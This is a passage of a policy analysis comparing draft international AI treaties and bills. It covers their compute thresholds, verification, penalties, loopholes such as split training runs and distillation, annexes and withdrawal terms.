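| Jurisdictional certification (IAIO) | None | Such as 10²⁴ FLOP | National regulator, which the IAIO audits | Training plans, to the regulator | License breaches, with no minimum penalty | Outline |
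| MAGIC | 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium | None | Nobody | No schedule known | Leaks by the consortium's researchers | Outline |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Each state, by implication | Large hardware sites, to authorities that do not exist yet | Left to "appropriate measures" | "Undertakes to" |
| Framework Convention | "Unacceptable" risk | "Manageable" risk | National authorities | Left to a protocol | Left to a protocol | Outline |
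| *A Narrow Path* | Dangerous abilities, not FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Independent national regulator | Hardware and customers, to the regulator | Prosecution possible, no set penalty | Outline |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None; pause if risk is unacceptable | Number left to safety institutes | Safety institutes, in effect | Customers' computation, to a national authority | Left to each state | "Should" |
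| MIRI agreement (November 2025) | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors together | Each run in advance, and a chip register, to the CTB | Restricted research | "Agrees to", "shall" |
| British superintelligence bill | ASI, at any size | None | Nobody | Suppliers' capacity and largest customers, to the Home Secretary | Developing ASI; automated AI research | "Must" |

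The MIRI agreement has the least consistent wording. Each Party "does not develop" ASI under Article I, "agrees to ban" large training runs under Article IV(1), and "shall report" smaller ones under Article IV(2). The three phrases are probably equally binding, but lawyers tend to assume that different words in one treaty mean different things, so it would be better for negotiators to use one phrase throughout.

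### Three training runs

Suppose the agreement is in force and a member country has passed the laws it promised. A company there plans to train a new language model for ordinary commercial use and is considering three sizes.

- A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. At $3 an hour for each H100, running at full speed, it would cost about $4.2 million. The model has 70 billion parameters.
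- A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the size of GPT-3's, costing some $250,000. The model has 10 billion parameters.
- A run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could finish in under four days for about $4,200. The model has 800 million parameters.

| Draft | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous moratorium draft | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| TAISC | Banned for companies | Banned for companies | Free |
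| Jurisdictional certification (IAIO) | Needs a national license | No model license; company license unclear | No model license; company license unclear |
| MAGIC | Banned outside the consortium | Free | Free |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI | Banned | Needs proof of safeguards | Needs proof of safeguards |
| Framework Convention | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| *A Narrow Path*, with later briefs | No training license | No training license | No training license |
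| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| MIRI agreement | Banned | Declared in advance; needs American and Chinese approval | Free |
| British superintelligence bill | Depends on aims and abilities | Depends on aims and abilities | Depends on aims and abilities |

Five of the ten drafts would stop the company from carrying out the largest run, though TAISC and MAGIC would let an international laboratory do it. Miotti's 2023 treaty bans this run, but the licensing scheme his organization later proposed would not require a training license for it. Under that scheme, the data center would still need a license, and the bans on dangerous abilities would still apply. The change shows how far the frontier moved between the two proposals.

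The drafts differ most on the middle run. Depending on the text, the company may not train the model at all, must satisfy its own government, must persuade officials from two countries, or can start immediately. The MIRI agreement sets a stricter limit on post-training, so it would ban the run if the company spent the same 3 × 10²³ FLOP on improving a model that existed before the agreement.

Most drafts that set a numerical threshold do not restrict the smallest run. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI, however, would require the company to show safeguards for it, even though the run costs less than laptops for a small office. The anonymous moratorium draft bans the run only because of the model's size, so the company could legally use the same amount of computation on a model half as big. The MIRI agreement does not require the company to declare the run, but if the company used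 more than sixteen H100s, the chips would have to be in a declared facility.

Three drafts set no size threshold for training runs. The Framework Convention leaves its risk levels to a later protocol, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the number for safety institutes to set. The British bill bases its rules on what the developer intends and what the system can do, so a run of any size could be a crime if its purpose were to teach a model to break into networks on its own.

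PauseAI, a protest movement, proposes an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. That threshold would cover the two larger runs. The agency would allow general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety could be guaranteed. The largest run might well produce such a system, because developers now get more capability from the same computation than OpenAI did in 2023.

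### The case for computation as a legal trigger

A law that requires permission before an activity starts must rely on something that can be determined beforehand. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that training computation is the best option. They reject tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger because such tests miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their owners that would let governments stop large training runs.

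Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They add that numerical caps avoid disputes over what qualitative terms mean. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, for example, the safety institutes would have to agree on what "unacceptable" means before any government had to act.

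Lawmakers have long had to choose between fixed limits and general standards. A speed limit penalizes a careful driver on an empty road and permits a careless one just below the limit. A duty to drive safely handles both cases correctly but leaves everyone less sure of what is legal. A FLOP limit is like a speed limit. It will sometimes stop a harmless weather model and permit a dangerous small one, but an engineer can work out in advance whether her project exceeds it.

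Arms control treaties also rely on counting. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. That limit kept its meaning because a warhead was about as destructive ten years later. A limit measured in FLOPs allows more capable AI each year as algorithms improve, so it needs a revision procedure much more than a warhead limit does.

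### The case against it

The usual way to account for better algorithms is to let officials revise the computation limit. The European Commission can update the EU's threshold without going through the full legislative process, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have given a state agency a similar power. Such powers don't determine what the new limit should be. Al Ramiah and her co-authors suggest using broad tests of ability to set it. For example, if a developer matched the best existing model's scores with a quarter of the computation, regulators would cut the limit to a quarter of its previous level.

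The idea is sensible but has two weaknesses. Regulators learn about the improvement only after someone has trained the more efficient model, and a developer with a better method has a strong incentive to keep its scores private. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a large safety margin until testing improves, which would help with imprecise tests but not with undisclosed scores.

Training limits also don't cover what happens after training. Scher and colleagues concede that AI may be becoming less dependent on large training runs, and point to OpenAI's o-series models, which do more of their computing when they answer. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI mentions better prompting (better instructions to a finished model) as one reason to lower its thresholds. MIRI's whitelist of approved methods, by contrast, applies only to methods that change a model's parameters, so a breakthrough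 in prompting would need no approval.

Limits on hardware speed have another problem, which is that a chip's top speed can exaggerate what it does in practice because it often waits for data from its memory. Suppose a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second but can fetch only 5 trillion numbers a second. If a job needs 100 operations for each number, the chip manages 500 trillion operations a second, half its top speed. A second chip with the same top speed and memory twice as fast would do twice as much useful work, yet a rule based on speed alone would treat the two as equal. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider memory and connection speed too complicated for the main trigger and would use them for secondary checks. The MIRI agreement uses memory to decide which groups of chips owners must declare. This seems a reasonable compromise because an inspector can read a chip's memory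 from its specification.

On balance, the amount of computation a training run uses is a good reason to make a company report the run or submit to inspection, since a mistake leads to some paperwork and a delay. It is a weaker reason to forbid a run, and a treaty that forbids runs on that basis should have a procedure for exceptions. The MIRI agreement has one, but the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI does not.

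### How much the drafts really agree

Seven of the ten drafts use computation to determine when their rules apply, and five set one threshold for oversight and another for a ban. Many include a way to revise the limits, and nearly all rely on national law to regulate companies.

TAISC, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI and the MIRI agreement each have a middle band of computation, but the bands differ in width and in how they treat companies. The top of the band is 250 times the bottom in TAISC, 1,000 times in the Prohibition treaty and 100 times in the MIRI agreement. Within it, TAISC excludes companies, the Prohibition treaty requires safeguards from them, and the MIRI agreement subjects them to foreign approval. Only under the MIRI agreement would the treaty body also monitor medium-sized runs to learn how much developers can now do with a given amount of computation, so that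 it could lower the ban threshold in time.

The drafts also differ in how they use their best-known number, 10²⁴ FLOP. Trager and colleagues' plan gives it only as an example of where licensing might begin, while MAGIC, the Prohibition treaty and the MIRI agreement ban companies from exceeding it. The limit has also become looser over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025 was equivalent to a run about nine times as large in November 2023. To be as strict as Miotti and Wasil's limit, the MIRI agreement's would have had to be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

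### Shared authors and borrowed text

Agreement among drafts counts for more if their writers reached it separately, but many did not. Miotti worked on four texts. Bilge wrote TAISC and co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, and in their paper proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues thank him for his insights. Otto Barten, a co-author of that treaty, wrote *How to Catch a GPU* with Raymond Koopmanschap, who also worked on the Compute Pause Button. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI also co-wrote the Pause Button paper, which takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI research by Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

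These links come from ordinary collaboration, which is common in small fields. But a new paper from this group recommending a FLOP limit adds less evidence than one by people outside it would.

The drafts also share sources for some of their wording. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* names the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and TAISC as sources of its principles. Its Article IX, a promise to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race, closely follows Article VI of the NPT, with AI in place of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues modeled their preamble on the NPT's and borrowed language on satellites and other remote monitoring from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Their procedure for settling disputes comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but gives a state five days instead of ten to explain itself.

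Even the definitions of AI are related. Both drafts include systems that perform tasks under "varying and unpredictable" circumstances or conditions, but both borrowed from US legislation, so the shared phrase doesn't show that two groups independently judged it right. Miotti and Wasil's version repeats, almost word for word, a definition from a 2019 US defense law. Scher and colleagues adapted theirs from a whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, and admit that it may be broad enough to cover a spell-checker.

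The drafters drew on nuclear and chemical agreements, which typically include a treaty body, declarations, inspections and a promise to share peaceful benefits. Scher and colleagues say that precedent shows a mechanism is feasible, not that it will work for AI. They add that the NPT did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that a treaty against ASI would have to work without a single failure.

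Some of the borrowing from existing treaties is loose. MIRI says its Executive Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, which it attributes to the NPT. That board has 35 member states and can outvote any of them, whereas MIRI's council starts with two members, each able to block any decision. The council looks much more like a bilateral arms control commission.

The four recurring features deserve different amounts of confidence. Using computation as a trigger has the best independent support, since the EU and the US government adopted it while their AI companies were free to object, and Trager's co-authors included two people from Microsoft. Drafters who accept that algorithms improve will almost inevitably make limits revisable. The drafts rely on national law because that is how treaties reach companies. The specific tiers and numbers have the weakest support, because they appear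 mainly in texts by people who worked together or read one another's drafts.

Not everyone in this circle relied on computation limits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues preferred descriptions of risk to a FLOP count, and by 2026 ControlAI had left computation limits out of its British bill.

### Who should give permission

The drafts disagree most sharply over who decides whether to allow a training run that is neither clearly safe nor banned. Trager and colleagues give the decision to national regulators, PauseAI gives it to an international agency, and the MIRI agreement requires inspectors from two rival governments to consent.

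Trager's plan and MIRI's both respond to distrust between states, but in opposite ways. Trager and colleagues would keep foreign inspectors away from the models because they fear the inspectors would steal secrets. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's plan, fear that governments would lie about their own companies, so they would put foreign inspectors inside data centers. An international agency is a compromise, though the United States and China would both care about the nationalities of its staff.

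The best arrangement depends on the states involved. Britain and the United States have already tested models together, and either could probably accept the other's license. The United States and China could not rely on each other's regulators that way. The arms control treaties that MIRI cites are precedents for letting rivals inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving certain factories. But they could not tell the other country what to build within the treaty's limits, so the treaty is not a precedent for the veto in MIRI's draft.

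### A standing ban or a conditional pause

Under a standing ban, such as MIRI's, training above the limit is illegal until states agree to allow it, whereas under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty it is legal until safety institutes find an unacceptable risk. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a system is dangerous. In that case, a ban stops the company in the example from starting its largest run, while the conditional treaty probably lets it start, with the model tested along the way.

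Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Scholefield and colleagues accept that early action would be better but doubt governments will take it. They think people may respond only after concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents, partly to build support for stronger measures.

A pause amounts to a ban if the condition for lifting it is too strict to meet. PauseAI would let developers go beyond GPT-4 if their systems' safety "can be guaranteed", but nobody can guarantee that now. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending a ban, including a field of alignment research with years of success, agreement that its methods work, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They add that leaders may also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power.

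The main choice is therefore who has to persuade whom. Under MIRI's ban, a state that wants to continue development must persuade both the United States and China. Under a conditional pause, a state that wants to stop it must persuade the institutes, and then the government of the country where the developer works. For systems that could cause irreversible harm, the ban is safer, provided that its limit is high enough to exclude ordinary models. The conditional pause is easier for governments to accept and gives them some oversight in the meantime.

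### Whether to name a crime

The anonymous moratorium draft and the British bill require criminal penalties. Most of the others leave them to each state or do not mention them. Some may omit them because they are modeled on treaties that lack them. The NPT regulates the conduct of governments and has no clause on criminal law. But Miotti and Wasil's title echoes the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which calls for criminal penalties against people who break it. Scher and colleagues cite the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, but do not copy the convention's clause that required the United States to pass it.

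One argument for letting each country choose its own penalties is that countries punish companies differently, and a regulator can often impose a large fine faster than a prosecutor can win a trial. But an engineer could then move to wherever the penalty was lightest. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, so a country that only fined companies for illegal training might refuse to send her abroad for trial.

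Some drafters rely on pressure between states instead. Trager and colleagues would restrict trade with countries that fail certification, and the MIRI agreement allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This supports trade restrictions, but such restrictions punish a whole country for what may be one company's decision.

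An international court is another possibility, and Pearce (2025) looks to the International Criminal Court for lessons in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*. That court acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to, so a similar court for AI would only supplement national offenses. The most obvious national offense is knowingly training a model above a treaty's FLOP limit, but no draft treaty with such a limit plainly requires states to create it.

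## What the drafts leave unspecified

Negotiators could add the missing offense in one sentence. Other gaps are harder to fix. Some hardly matter because national law would fill them automatically, but the serious ones would let a developer or government avoid the main duties while complying with the text.

### The elements of an offense

The table sets two draft treaties and the British bill beside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which several of the drafters used as a model.

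| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI | MIRI agreement | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Left to each state | Left to each state | Left to each state | Intention or recklessness |
| Attempts | Left to each state | Left to each state | Left to each state | Steps toward ASI are offenses |
| Companies | Covered | Left to each state | Covered ("organizations") | Covered |
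| Nationals abroad | Covered | Not required | Not required | Not covered |
| Minimum penalty | None | None | None | None |

Leaving out intent and attempts does the least harm, because every country's criminal law already has general rules on both, and courts usually apply them to new offenses. Rules on company liability vary more between countries. Germany, for example, does not convict companies of crimes but fines them under a separate body of law. A treaty can allow for this by requiring effective penalties for companies, whether criminal or not.

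What nationals do abroad is a bigger problem, because the United States and Britain normally punish only acts on their own territory unless a treaty requires them to go further.

The lack of a minimum penalty follows the Convention, but it would hinder extradition, because many extradition treaties cover only offenses punishable by at least a year in prison. A draft could solve this by requiring a maximum sentence of at least a year for the offense. Judges could still impose less.

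### States that promise laws and do not pass them

The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a guide to how states may implement even a treaty that explicitly requires them to pass penal laws. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) tracks seven "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no chemical industry to declare. They include definitions, prohibitions, penalties and coverage of nationals abroad.

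| Parties reporting | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covering all the initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Laws covering some of them | 35 | 36 |
| No law, or no information | 47 | 27 |
| Full coverage of nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |

In 2025, 28 years after the Convention entered into force, 130 of its 193 Parties (67%) had complete laws. That number rose by 23 in twelve years. At that pace, the other 63 would need more than thirty years to complete theirs.

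These figures rely on states' own reports. When a government does not reply, the OPCW generally keeps the status it last recorded for that state. Only nine of the 27 states without reported laws answered in 2025. Some draft laws have been stalled for years. The figures also cover only enacted laws, so a state with complete laws may never have inspected anyone.

The Convention set no deadline for these laws. In 2003 its members adopted an action plan that asked every state to finish by November 2005, and many did not. The consequences have been mild. The OPCW sends reminders, reviews draft laws and pairs experienced governments with less experienced ones. In the year to July 2025 it also ran a program to persuade four decision makers from one country that it needed a law. The members can suspend a state's rights, but when they did this to Syria in 2021, the reason was chemical attacks.

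For AI, how much missing national laws matter depends on which countries lack them. A country with no chemical plants does little harm by having no chemical weapons law, and the same is true of AI laws in a country with no data centers, until a developer builds one there to escape the rules at home. The MIRI agreement partly guards against this by requiring its technical body, the CTB, to approve every transfer of AI chips. The other drafts have no such control, so missing laws would matter more under them.

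The Convention's record on updates is worse. In 2019 its members added chemicals to the most tightly controlled list, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change was part of national law in only 82 states, or 43%. Another 12 had begun the process of adopting it.

An AI limit would need updating much more often than the Convention's list of chemicals. If better algorithms triple efficiency each year, a national law that is five years out of date permits training runs 243 times too large. Some states avoided this delay for chemicals because their laws refer directly to the Convention's list, so a change to the list can apply without a new statute. An AI treaty could require every Party to write its law this way, and require the treaty body to publish the current limit well before anyone can be prosecuted under it.

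None of the draft treaties sets a deadline for passing penal laws. The MIRI agreement gives Parties 120 days to find and declare their chip clusters, but a government needs legal powers to search private buildings and move private property. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 and passed its implementing act in October 1998, about 18 months later. At that pace, the United States would miss MIRI's deadline by more than a year unless Congress acted before ratification. A treaty could avoid this problem by starting a state's membership only when it has deposited a copy of its law.

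The certification plan by Trager and colleagues specifies most clearly what happens if a state never legislates. The state gets no certificate, and members restrict trade with it. Under the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council can respond to any violation by calling for sanctions or requiring a Party to give up hardware. But the United States and China can each block these measures, including those against themselves. The agreement's article on the use of force lists the violations that can justify force, and failing to pass a penal law is not among them.

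### What a permit covers and when it ends

Six of the ten drafts require permission for some development. None of the six sets a numerical risk level above which officials must refuse a permit. Most leave what happens after a permit is issued to national regulators, who can adapt their existing licensing rules. These gaps matter more in the MIRI agreement because it takes the permit decision away from national regulators.

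Approval under that agreement covers a single training run, and afterward the developer may use the model indefinitely. The CTB can test the finished model, but it uses the results to revise the limits for future runs. If a test a year later showed that the model could design a dangerous virus, nobody would have an express power to withdraw it, because the CTB's power to pause applies to training and the developer would have broken no rule. Trager and colleagues and *A Narrow Path* would let a regulator revoke a license. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI requires states to rehearse withdrawing a model from its users, a requirement that would be a useful addition to MIRI's text.

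A company also cannot appeal directly. Only a Party can raise a concern under Article XI, so a refused developer must first persuade its government to take up the case. The other government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but the Executive Council has no deadline for a decision. The September version let Parties appeal against excessive delay, but the November version dropped that right.

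The fifteen articles also contain no rule on who pays if an approved model causes a disaster, or on whether approval protects the developer. Other treaties settle liability in advance. The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear damage makes a plant's operator liable without proof of fault, even if it had a license and followed its terms. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects makes the launching state pay for harm on the ground. An AI treaty could copy either rule. Without a liability rule, a victim in a third country might argue that the United States and China share responsibility because their inspectors signed the approval.

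### Splitting a training run

Computation limits need a rule for adding up work done in several stages. Suppose a developer in a member country wants to train a new model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times MIRI's ban threshold. It could split the training into several runs, each starting from the model saved at the end of the previous one, and produce much the same model as a single run would.

| Plan | If Article IV counts each run separately | If it adds the runs together |
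|---|---|---|
| One run of 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |
| One run of 9 × 10²³, then 24 of 8.75 × 10²² | Allowed with 25 approvals | Banned |
| 1,000 runs of 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed without any declaration | Banned |

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". One could read "process" to cover all thousand stages in the last plan. This reading would also cover training that resumes from a saved copy after a hardware failure, which happens often, and few would say a crash should reset the count. But the same article treats further training after a model's initial training as a separate run, and Article IV gives that later run its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. The text therefore divides the training of one model into several runs and has no clause that adds them up, so the developer's lawyers would have a respectable argument that each stage counts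 separately.

Other parts of the agreement make the trick harder. The second plan needs 25 approvals, and an inspector who recognized that they were all for the same model would refuse. The third needs none. On a thousand H100s at full speed, each stage would take about 50 minutes and the whole job 35 days. But a cluster of that size must be in a declared facility, where Article VII requires continuous checks on how operators use the chips, so inspectors would probably notice. The developer could avoid these checks by using sixteen chips that it need not declare, but the job would then take six years.

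Article VIII restricts only research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", so it does not cover saving a file and loading it again, which involves no research.

In practice, the CTB would object and rewrite its definitions unless the United States or China vetoed the change. A criminal court applying a statute that copied MIRI's definitions would probably acquit a developer who had kept every run under the limit.

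Miotti and Wasil's earlier treaty handles split development work better, because its limits apply to an AI system and the total computation required to develop it, which stays the same however the work is divided. The EU's AI Act goes further by counting the "cumulative" computation used for training. An AI treaty could adopt this approach and count every operation that changes a model's parameters toward that model's total, including operations on an earlier model from which it was built.

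### Distillation, synthetic data and long answers

A cumulative rule still needs to define which computation counts. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, a technique called distillation. MIRI's definition of training does not count the computation used to run the larger model.

Suppose a developer uses an existing model with a trillion parameters to write two trillion tokens of training text. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so writing the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a new model with 70 billion parameters on that text takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The whole job uses about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only the training, about a sixth of the total, counts, and that is below the ban threshold.

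Officials would have some control over distillation. They would examine the data for any run above 10²² FLOP and could recognize text that a model had written. Article II also lists data generation as a method of creating frontier models, so the CTB could leave distillation off its whitelist. That would be heavy-handed, since ordinary developers use synthetic text for harmless purposes such as filling gaps in rare languages. A more proportionate solution, found in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, is to count the computation used to generate synthetic data toward the model's total.

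Computation at inference, when a finished model answers a request, is harder to regulate. A laboratory could use 10²⁵ operations to run an approved model on one scientific problem without reaching any limit in the MIRI agreement. But if a treaty counted all use toward the limit, as the 2023 treaty could be read to do, popular models would eventually become illegal. A treaty could sensibly count inference when the output is used to train another model, and ask operators to declare other unusually large inference jobs.

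### What officials could check a declaration against

A declaration is useful only if others can check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods for doing so when a government is determined to cheat. It finds that most need years of research, although physical access to data centers could often replace the missing technology.

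One method is to account for every chip's time. The operator keeps a record of jobs. Inspectors rerun a sample of them in a data center that both sides trust and compare the results. They then check whether the unexplained time would be enough for an illegal run.

Even inside a building that inspectors can enter, the threshold for declaring a training run is much harder to police than the threshold for banning one. A thousand H100s have 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, enough for 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. If inspectors verify 90% of that time, the rest could supply at most 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is well short of the ban threshold but about 25 times the level at which the MIRI agreement requires a declaration. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²² FLOP, inspectors would have to verify all but 2,800 chip-hours, or 99.6% of the total.

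Scher and Thiergart also favor slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' questions over slow outside links, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. This suits limits near the current frontier better than MIRI's lower limits, because 128 H100s working alone at full speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months and 10²² in under a day.

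Special hardware could compare what is in a chip's memory with what the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until such hardware exists, the best checks are old ones. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, and officials can interview staff and protect whistleblowers, who can reveal what sensors would miss.

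Surprise inspections are the main check on sites that a Party has not declared. The MIRI agreement gives the Party 24 hours to open a site and allows officials to search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. It caps these inspections at 20 a year in each Party's territory. Twenty is probably enough for a small country, but few for the United States or China, where a hidden cluster could be in any of thousands of warehouses.

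The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI has neither inspectors nor a procedure for reviewing declarations, so a state that made a false one would not be caught unless another state's spies exposed it. The certification plan and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty rely mostly on national authorities, which can check domestic companies but have less reason to expose their own government.

### Military and state programs

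Penalties in national law work badly against a government's own projects. MIRI's Article IX requires each Party to create an agency that, in such a case, would have to investigate its own government's defense ministry. A president who had ordered secret training would be unlikely to let that investigation succeed. The real checks on state programs are inspection and foreign intelligence.

The certification plan leaves out military AI, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI covers it but provides no inspectors. The MIRI agreement goes furthest, but it allows lighter checks at facilities sensitive for national security, without defining "sensitive" or setting minimum checks that every facility must accept.

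Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the concession. Intelligence agencies and armed forces own large computers that have nothing to do with AI, and they would never give a foreign inspector unrestricted access to them. The paper acknowledges that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. It could also make cheating easier, since a government planning to cheat would use the sites that are inspected least. The agreement could reduce this risk by limiting how many chips a Party may keep at sensitive sites. A total cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents would at least mean that a cheating government needed weeks, not hours, to pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

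### Leaving the details to annexes

The MIRI agreement refers seven times, in bracketed notes, to annexes that do not yet exist. They would define AI chips and chip-making equipment, explain how officials monitor approved training runs and chip factories, and set rules for destroying old chips. Scher and colleagues defend this by comparing the agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA.

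The comparison with the NPT is partly fair. No one expects a think tank to draft an inspection manual, and technical rules for AI would go out of date if they were fixed in the articles. But the NPT had advantages that the AI drafts lack. The IAEA's statute dated from 1956, so when the treaty took effect in 1970, an agency with inspectors and some experience already existed. The NPT also required states that joined at the start to begin talks on inspections within 180 days and bring an agreement into force within 18 months after that. MIRI's annexes have no deadline, though the 120-day period for declaring chips starts immediately.

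The NPT set a timetable for inspection agreements and gave an agency the job of inspecting, but its gaps still caused serious problems. North Korea joined in 1985 and did not bring its inspection agreement into force until 1992. Iraq accepted inspections, but they focused on the material it had declared, and it ran a secret weapons program until the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The IAEA approved a model for wider inspections in 1997, 27 years after the treaty took effect, and states could still refuse it. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement on superintelligence must not fail even once. If so, the NPT's history is a reason not to leave the details until later.

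The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for a treaty of this kind. Its negotiators wrote a long Verification Annex before anyone signed. Article VI requires yearly declarations "in accordance with the Verification Annex", as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) notes, and the annex sets the deadlines. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain must report the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end. It must report planned work at least 90 days before the year begins for the most dangerous chemicals, and at least 60 days before for the other listed chemicals. The MIRI agreement requires a report on a training run only "prior to initiation", so a developer could submit a huge data set one day and ask to start the next.

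An annex can set lead times, inspection methods and the current size of each limit. The rules that determine who has broken the treaty, such as how to count several training runs toward a limit, belong in the treaty itself, because a government cannot judge what it is agreeing to without them.

### How the limits would end

A ban meant to last until AI is safe needs a way to decide when that is. The MIRI agreement has unlimited duration, and its articles contain no exit criteria. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in the accompanying paper, but these would not bind the Parties. In practice the limits would end when the United States and China agreed to raise them.

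Finke found no exact exit criteria in earlier treaties. He judged possible criteria by how accurately they track the danger, how much freedom they leave states, how easily others can verify them and whether they have precedents, and gave accuracy the most weight.

The simple conditions for lifting the limits do poorly on accuracy. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final year preparing to race. Lifting the limits after a period without accidents would tempt anyone who wanted to keep the limits to cause an accident. A period without accidents under the limits is also little evidence of what would happen without them.

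Safety tests are more accurate in principle but easy to get wrong. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. States that relied on the first result would have relaxed a treaty's limits too soon.

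Finke would therefore have a new organization propose the conditions within five years. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and the Parties would have to approve them. If the Parties could not agree in time, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end.

Deciding later when to lift the limits is more realistic than writing the conditions now, but it matters a great deal what happens if states can't agree. Under Finke's plan an extension needs agreement, so a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the limits to lapse. Under MIRI's plan, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place forever by refusing to raise the threshold. Governments would find Finke's plan easier to join, but MIRI's is safer if the danger is as great as MIRI thinks. Negotiators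 could compromise by keeping the limits in force after five years unless a large majority, including both leading AI powers, voted to change them.

### Leaving early

A state may also want to leave while the limits still apply. The table compares the notice it would have to give under several treaties, Finke's proposal and the MIRI agreement. All of them require the state to cite extraordinary events as its reason.

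| Text | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | A state at war stays bound until the conflict ends |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | None |
| MIRI agreement | 12 months | Give up or disable chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

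Finke gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X of the NPT sets three. He worries about states outside the treaty catching up, and would drop the withdrawal clause if none could, while the MIRI drafters worry about members that leave. MIRI's September treaty had the same terms, and under it a state that had left could still face sanctions or force if it tried to build superintelligence.

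MIRI's withdrawal conditions would be hard to apply to the United States and China, the two states that matter most. A departing country must move its chips to a place that the Executive Council approves or make them unusable. If the United States were leaving, it would keep its council seat during its year of notice and could veto every proposed location. The agreement also has no rule for an empty seat. If the United States left before anyone else had joined the council, China would be the council's only member and could amend the agreement alone. Other governments should insist on a rule that ends or suspends the council's powers when a founding member leaves.

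Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards against withdrawal that their draft does not include. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or keep important data centers in third countries that would seize them if a member withdrew. Both ideas would make leaving much harder, but they would require more trust in the hardware or the host country than either government has shown so far.

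The notice period also needs careful wording. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only one more day. Many governments still do not recognize the withdrawal. A clause restarting the full notice period after any suspension would have ruled out that argument, and omitting one would matter more in an AI treaty with a twelve-month notice period.
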